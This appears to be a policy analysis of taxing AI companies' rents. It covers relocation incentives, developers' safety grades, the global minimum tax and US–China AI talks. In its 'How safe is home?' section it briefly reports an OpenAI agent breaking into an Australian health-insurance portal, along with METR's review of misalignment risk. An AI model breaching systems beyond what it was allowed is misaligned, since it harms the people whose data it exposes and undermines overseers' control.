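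The state laws mostly require companies to describe and follow precautions they have chosen themselves. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, as a way to collect evidence while the technology changes quickly. They conclude, however, that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information on serious incidents. In most cases, an incident counts as critical only if it causes death, injury or enormous damage. Losing such rules would therefore make only a modest difference to safety, especially if a company kept following its own framework.

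### What Washington can do without a law

The federal government has no general law on frontier AI. Three bills before Congress would give it the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The strictest bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed safety commitments at the White House in September 2026. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Nobody yet knows what the auditors will be able to see or what happens if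 a company ignores them.

Even so, the US government has already restricted new models. In June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to have Anthropic suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, over national security concerns. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it.

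The strongest reason to think that relocation would make AI development less safe is that the US government would have less direct control over a model trained and released in, say, Canada. It could still put pressure on a laboratory in Toronto through the laboratory's chips and American customers. Canada would have to develop a similar ability to assess models and be willing to use it, and it might hesitate to delay the products of a company it had just attracted with low taxes.

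A partial move would weaken this oversight less. If the laboratory kept its headquarters in San Francisco and trained its next model in Alberta, American officials could still order the company to hold the model back. The new data center would be one more place where thieves could steal the model's weights, but there is little public evidence on how well developers protect weights in any country. None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index specifically covers weight security.

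### If foreign developers grew instead

The index gives the clearest comparison of developers' practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by June 3, 2026, using a scale on which an A is 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47. xAI scored 0.65, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

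The average grade is 1.78 for the five American-owned companies and 0.74 for the three Chinese ones. This is evidence that shifting AI development to China would make it less safe on average. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two averages. A shift from Anthropic to Z.ai would reduce safety by these grades, while a shift from xAI to Z.ai would slightly improve it. A shift from almost any of these companies to Mistral would reduce safety, even though the EU regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

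The grades don't measure risk per unit of work, so we can't divide one by another to get a break-even leakage rate. They also depend heavily on what companies disclose. Only one of the Chinese companies answered the institute's survey, and a company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would get a low grade. The panel also graded current harms and public messaging, which may have little to do with the chance of a catastrophe. Plans for controlling very advanced AI matter more to that chance, and no company got better than a D+ on them.

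CAISI measures the models themselves, and has evaluated Chinese models on capability, cost, security and censorship. It found, for instance, that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. That is useful to know about a product, but it has little bearing on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. CAISI also belongs to a department whose secretary used an earlier evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates," which is a reason for some caution about how officials present its findings. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), which assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities, is less exposed to this problem because British and American government testers did the work together.

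Foreign governments could test these Chinese models partly because their developers release them openly. Open release makes misuse harder to prevent, but it lets outsiders look for flaws without the developer's permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, lists evaluations of open models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

Reports from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, give a mixed picture of China. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank takes the possible loss of control over very advanced AI seriously but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

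Under rules from 2023, many public AI services in China have to pass a security assessment and register with the government, though these rules focus largely on content. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a proposal for eight standards for AI agents, six of them prioritized for the next year or two. The standards deal mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, but the proposal also mentions limits on agents' autonomy. A Chinese research institute, CAICT, runs safety assessments that companies can register for, according to the newsletter ChinAI.

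The Chinese state could also impose strict rules quickly if it became worried, as its reversal of the Manus sale suggests. An American who expects this might put f for China close to h in the long run. For now, the limited credit that the Future of Life Institute gives Chinese companies for safety comes mostly from their government's rules rather than their own efforts.

### How safe is home?

A high f raises total risk only if it is higher than h, and American developers' record suggests that h isn't low. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet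 capable enough to do such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

Anthropic has the best grade in the index. If its safety depends mostly on its models' limited capabilities, the risk from each unit of its work will probably grow as the models improve. This also applies to any foreign competitor that reaches the same level.

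By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data. The government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so California's law probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the breach. The episode also shows that keeping AI development in San Francisco didn't prevent it from causing harm in Australia.

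These disclosures don't prove that OpenAI is more dangerous than DeepSeek, which may have had similar incidents without publishing them. Outsiders know more about h than about f because American companies allow more scrutiny, which is itself a reason to prefer that the work stay with them. But the incidents and METR's review make it hard to believe that the remaining risk at home is small. If h were close to zero, the break-even leakage rate would be too, and almost any leakage would make the world less safe.

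An American who thinks AI development is as dangerous in allied countries as in the United States, and twice as dangerous in China, would therefore have little reason to worry about a rent tax that moved a few projects to Canada. They should worry about a tax that slowed American laboratories and sent many of their chips to Chinese ones. Someone who thinks the American lead keeps AI safe would object even to a small delay, but would first have to explain why the companies with that lead have been giving up their promises to use it for safety.

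## Whether countries could coordinate

If every country taxed AI rents at the same rate, a company couldn't reduce its tax by moving. But governments may struggle to agree on a common rate, because each can gain by charging a little less than the others.

### Why governments undercut each other

Suppose Britain and Canada each host one AI laboratory. Each laboratory earns a rent of 100 and could move to the other country at no cost and earn the same there. Each government values a laboratory's jobs and expertise at 20, on top of the tax it collects, and can tax rents at 40 or 30 percent. Each cell of the table shows Britain's gain first and Canada's second.

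| | Canada charges 40% | Canada charges 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Britain charges 40% | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| Britain charges 30% | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

If Britain and Canada both charge 40 percent, each government collects 40 in tax and gains 20 in other benefits. If Canada then cuts its rate to 30 percent, the British laboratory moves there. Canada gets 50 from each laboratory and Britain gets nothing. Britain has the same incentive to cut, because it does better at 30 percent whichever rate Canada charges. Both therefore cut their rates and end up with 50 each, although each would have 60 if both kept the higher rate.

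The governments may not stop at 30 percent either, because one of them could then raise its gain from 50 to 80 by cutting its rate to 20 percent. A government might even pay a laboratory to come, since it values having the laboratory at 20 even if it collects no tax.

Now suppose moving is harder, as in the earlier example of a company that would earn 70 abroad and pay 5 to get there. If Canada charges 30 percent and Britain charges 40 percent, a British laboratory keeps 44 by moving and 60 by staying, so neither laboratory moves.

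| | Canada charges 40% | Canada charges 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Britain charges 40% | 60, 60 | 60, 50 |
| Britain charges 30% | 50, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each government now does best by charging 40 percent, whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. Canada could still attract the British laboratory by charging 7 percent, but it would collect only about 52 from the two laboratories together, compared with 60 from its own laboratory at 40 percent.

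A country without a laboratory gives up no revenue by charging a 7 percent tax. If the British laboratory moved there, that country would gain about 25 and Britain would lose 60. An agreed minimum rate of 15 percent would prevent the move, because the laboratory would then keep at most 54.5 by leaving. Britain and Canada would need other countries to accept that minimum, but those countries would not have to match their 40 percent rate.

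### The 15 percent minimum tax

By 2021, most of the world's countries (more than 135) had agreed to a 15 percent global minimum tax as part of a larger reform led by the OECD, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). The tax covers multinationals in nearly all industries with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million.

1. The company adds up its profit and its taxes in each country. Wherever the taxes come to less than 15 percent of the profit, it owes a top-up tax.
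2. It deducts an allowance for real activity from its profit in that country. The allowance will eventually be 5 percent of payroll and 5 percent of the value of tangible assets, such as buildings and chips. During a transition period the percentages are higher, at 9.4 and 7.4 in 2026.
3. It multiplies the remaining profit by the difference between 15 percent and the tax rate it already pays there.
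4. The country where the profit arose can collect the top-up. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and failing that, other countries where the company operates.

The rules on who collects the minimum tax weaken a country's incentive to undercut others. If a Caribbean island charges a British company nothing, Britain collects the 15 percent. The company saves much less by reporting its profit on the island, and the island gives up revenue it could have collected.

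The table compares two ways a British AI developer could earn $1.8 billion a year in a country with no profit tax. The profit could belong to a subsidiary that owns the rights to a model and has almost no staff or equipment, or it could come from the $10 billion data center described earlier. The table uses the permanent allowance of 5 percent and leaves out payroll, which would be small in both cases.

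| In billions of dollars a year | Rights to a model | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowance for tangible assets | 0 | 0.5 |
| Profit subject to the top-up | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Top-up tax at 15% | 0.27 | 0.195 |
| Profit after tax | 1.53 | 1.605 |

Because of the allowance, the tax falls mainly on profit above a modest return on real investment, so it works roughly like a rent tax. But investors in this data center require 15 percent a year and the allowance covers only 5 percent, so the tax also falls on part of the normal return. The developer still earns more than the $1.5 billion its investors need. The allowance also shrinks quickly as the chips depreciate in the company's accounts.

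Because of the same allowance, the developer pays less tax if it moves chips abroad than if it moves only the rights to its models. The minimum tax therefore protects better against profit shifting than against relocation. It still helps with both, because a higher foreign tax rate raises the highest safe home rate, though somewhat less for a company that could claim a large allowance.

The clearest early effect has been on low-tax governments, which the collection rules encourage to tax large multinationals themselves. In 2025, Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15 percent one for large multinationals, and the United Arab Emirates began charging them 15 percent.

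There is much less evidence about companies. The rules first applied in 2024, and Gidron, Wier and Zucman's estimates of global profit shifting end in 2023. According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, companies' first returns were due as early as June 2026. The OECD forecast that the tax would raise another $155 billion to $190 billion a year, but that was before the United States won an exemption.

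Governments can also collect the 15 percent minimum tax and return some of it to companies. A package that OECD negotiators agreed on in January 2026 protects certain tax incentives for companies with real activity in a country, as Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Pillar Two Framework* (2026) explains. A country could use such an incentive to attract data centers, so some of the competition over tax rates may shift to subsidies.

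### The American exemption

The same package exempts American companies from much of the minimum tax. RSM, a network of accounting firms, reports that 147 members of the OECD's negotiating group agreed to it. For financial years starting in 2026, neither the parent company's country nor other countries may collect a top-up tax from an eligible group. At first, only groups with American parent companies qualified. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the stated reason is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits firmly enough.

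American pressure helped bring about the exemption for U.S. multinationals. In 2025 Congress considered a "revenge tax" on companies and investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair to Americans. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) explains that Congress dropped the idea and the G7 governments then announced the exemption. Another law firm, Skadden (2026), points out that countries that apply the minimum tax still have to implement the exemption themselves.

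American companies still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits earned within its borders, so an American developer that moved its model rights to the Emirates would still pay 15 percent there. If it chose a country with no such tax, only the United States would tax the profit. American law taxes the foreign profits of American companies at 12.6 percent before credits for foreign taxes, and it lets a company average its taxes across high-tax and low-tax countries. High taxes paid in Germany could therefore reduce what the developer owes the United States on untaxed profits elsewhere. The global minimum tax prevents this by applying to each country separately.

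The exemption matters little for an American tax on AI rents, because Congress can decide whether the tax covers foreign subsidiaries. It matters more for a country like Britain. If Britain taxed AI rents and Google moved the profits from its London laboratory to a subsidiary in an untaxed country, Britain could no longer collect a top-up on them.

The exemption also gives an American laboratory a reason to keep its headquarters in the United States, because it would have to comply with the full minimum tax if it became a Canadian company. A Canadian laboratory has a reason to put itself under an American parent company. Debevoise notes that other countries can apply for the same treatment and that the negotiating group will reassess the arrangement by 2029. If many countries qualified, few would be left to collect the tax when a low-tax country didn't.

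### A share of the profit for customers' countries

Another part of the OECD's larger reform, Pillar One, would let countries tax some of the profit that large companies earn from customers within their borders. Windfall Trust, which works on how to share AI's economic gains, explains the calculation in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. A company's residual profit is its profit above 10 percent of revenue. Countries would divide a quarter of that residual profit according to where the company makes its sales.

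Suppose an AI developer has $40 billion of revenue and $20 billion of profit. Its residual profit is $16 billion, and a quarter of that, $4 billion, goes into the pool. If a tenth of its sales are in France, France may tax $400 million of the pool, which yields $100 million at a 25 percent rate. Moving the laboratory from San Francisco to Toronto wouldn't change France's share. The other three quarters of the residual profit would still be taxed under the existing rules, so the company could reduce its tax on that part by moving.

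The plan has stalled, mainly because of American objections. The United States would have to give up tax revenue from its own companies, and it collects most of the tax that some of them pay. Windfall Trust reports that Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there.

In the long run, Windfall Trust wants to raise the pooled share from a quarter to as much as half. In the example, France would then collect $200 million. The organization says this would change which countries receive the tax but not the total, which is true only if they charge the same rate. A dollar of profit that moved from the US federal tax base to France's would be taxed at 25 percent instead of 21.

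### A higher minimum rate or a global rent tax

Windfall Trust also proposes raising the minimum tax on the most profitable companies, perhaps to 25 percent. It roughly estimates that this would bring in at least $400 billion a year. In the earlier formula, raising the foreign tax rate from 15 to 25 percent would raise the highest safe home rate from 45.5 to 52.5 percent. A common minimum therefore gives each country more freedom to raise its own rate.

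But at that rate, the small allowance for real investment would become a serious flaw. The $10 billion data center would pay $325 million in tax on the $1.3 billion of its profit above the allowance. That would leave $1.475 billion, slightly less than investors require, so the developer wouldn't build it. If the allowance were 15 percent of assets instead of 5, the tax would be $75 million and the project would go ahead. Governments that want a higher minimum without discouraging investment would have to raise the allowance too.

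A global excess-profits tax would apply directly to economic rent. In 2020 the legal scholars Allison Christians and Tarcísio Diniz Magalhães proposed adding one to the OECD's plans. Such a tax could use a company's combined worldwide accounts, in which royalties between its subsidiaries cancel out, so shifting profit between subsidiaries would not reduce the total being taxed.

If the developer with $20 billion of profit had $50 billion of capital and its investors required a 15 percent return, $7.5 billion of the profit would cover that return and the remaining $12.5 billion would be rent. A 30 percent tax on the rent would raise $3.75 billion. If governments divided the revenue by sales, France would receive $375 million, and the developer couldn't reduce its bill by moving its research or chips. If they divided the revenue by where the research takes place, they would again have a reason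 to compete for laboratories, even with a common tax rate. The United States has the most to lose from dividing the revenue by sales and would probably argue for dividing it by research location.

### The United Nations talks

Developing countries have long complained that the OECD's rules favor its rich members, and they have moved part of the negotiation to the United Nations. According to Bajpai, governments are negotiating a general tax treaty and two protocols, one on resolving disputes and one on cross-border services, including digital ones. The services protocol could affect an AI developer that sells to a country where it has no office.

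The current session, in Nairobi, runs from November 30 to December 10, 2026. Three more are due in 2027 before the texts go to the General Assembly that September. The revised draft treaty, released on November 16, leaves several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), which presents the position of more than 100 campaign groups and trade unions, objected that the previous draft did not ensure fair taxation of multinationals and that both protocols relied heavily on the existing system.

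Only eight countries voted against the terms of the negotiations: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. But they matter more for AI than most of the countries that voted in favor. The American government has said it will reject whatever the talks produce. Other countries could still use a treaty to tax American developers' sales to their own residents, but they would risk tariffs like those the United States threatened over digital services taxes.

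### Which countries would be enough?

A coalition to tax AI rents could leave out most of the world, as long as it included the countries where frontier development can realistically take place. The table compares three groups, using Epoch AI's estimates of who has the compute.

| Countries taxing AI rents | Share of AI compute | Could a taxed laboratory escape by moving? | Would Chinese developers pay? |
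|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Yes, even to an allied country | No |
| United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Somewhat more | Yes, but members could withhold chips | No |
| The same countries and China | At least 82% | Yes, but members could withhold chips | Yes |

The four countries in the second group besides the United States have few frontier laboratories to tax, but they are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them, and the Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment that chip factories need. Together with the United States, they could make it very hard for a laboratory to do frontier work in a country that refused to tax it.

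In the earlier formula, if a chip shortage halved the company's foreign earnings from 70 to 35, the highest safe home rate would rise from 45.5 to about 75 percent. The members could then charge a high tax even if the Emirates kept its rate at 15 percent.

The chip suppliers have little reason to agree to this, however. They would lose sales to protect a tax that mostly benefits the American treasury. They have restricted exports to China on national security grounds, but it would be much harder to justify refusing chips to a Canadian laboratory because Canada's taxes are too low. The United States can already block many of these sales alone, so an agreement would mainly make those restrictions more reliable and harder to evade.

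China's participation would matter less than it does in climate policy, because China makes about half of the world's steel but has only about a tenth of its AI compute. Many Chinese laboratories also release their models for free and probably earn small rents, so a rent tax would raise little from them. The main benefit of China's participation would be to stop its developers from gaining on taxed American ones, but there is little risk of that under a well-designed rent tax.

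This assessment depends on the chip controls. If Huawei could make enough competitive chips for export, China could supply a laboratory that the coalition had cut off, and a coalition without China would lose much of its power.

### Penalties for countries that stay out

In his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus examined how such penalties could work. Countries have a reason to leave emissions cuts to others, because each pays for its own cuts while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world. In Nordhaus's proposal, club members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country then joins if the tariff would cost it more than the carbon price.

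Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club with a substantial carbon price was stable. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 a ton, many regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff.

A similar penalty could deter the country that, in the first example, charged 7 percent and gained 25 by attracting the British laboratory. If it exported goods worth 1,000 to the members over the same period and its exporters had to absorb a 3 percent tariff, the penalty would cost it 30, more than the 25 it gained. As with a high carbon price, a higher tax on rents would need a larger penalty. A laboratory with enormous rents can offer its new host a lot, and a small country that exports little to the members might accept the tariff.

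The more serious problem is that the United States might be the country outside the club. A tariff works well against a small country that needs access to a large market, but the American market is one of the largest. The American government has also already used the threat of penalties to win its exemption from the minimum tax, and any group that tried to force it to tax AI rents would expect similar threats. Penalties are much more likely to work if the United States wants the tax and is trying to bring in other countries.

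### Equal taxes do not mean equal safety rules

A tax agreement would remove only one reason to move. Suppose two countries both tax rents at 40 percent. A laboratory earns 100 in one but could earn 110 in the other, where weaker safety rules would let it release its models sooner. Moving costs 5, which the laboratory can't deduct. It would keep 60 by staying and 61 by leaving, so it would leave even though the tax rates are equal.

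A higher common tax would reduce this temptation. At 60 percent, the laboratory would keep 40 by staying and 39 by leaving, because the tax takes more than half of the extra profit from the weaker rules. But the effect is too small to rely on if the rules differ a lot. At the same rate, a laboratory that could earn 130 abroad would still keep 47 by leaving.

A safety agreement could make AI development about as safe in one country as in another, though companies could still move to avoid tax. The break-even leakage rate would then be 100 percent, and a tax that pushed some development abroad wouldn't raise total risk. A government that mainly worries about safety would gain more from such an agreement than from a common tax rate, but the agreement would be harder to enforce. Tax officials can start from audited accounts, whereas safety inspectors would need access to secret models and reliable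 tests for dangers that researchers don't fully understand.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for such an agreement, have started to talk about AI. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). In September, officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

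Later that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence." By mid-November, there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

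The next summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, led to reports of joint AI guardrails. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and China's leader thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition."

China's official account doesn't mention guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. A longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence, agriculture and energy. On the same day, however, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. The two leaders have expressed a common interest in AI safety but have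 not published any rules that a laboratory would have to follow.

The most specific commitment concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent also said that American restrictions on chips would continue and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

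Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nor the remarks by Trump and Bessent mention taxing AI companies. A rule about military decisions would also not cover the testing and security of commercial models, which largely determine how much risk would increase if AI development moved to China.
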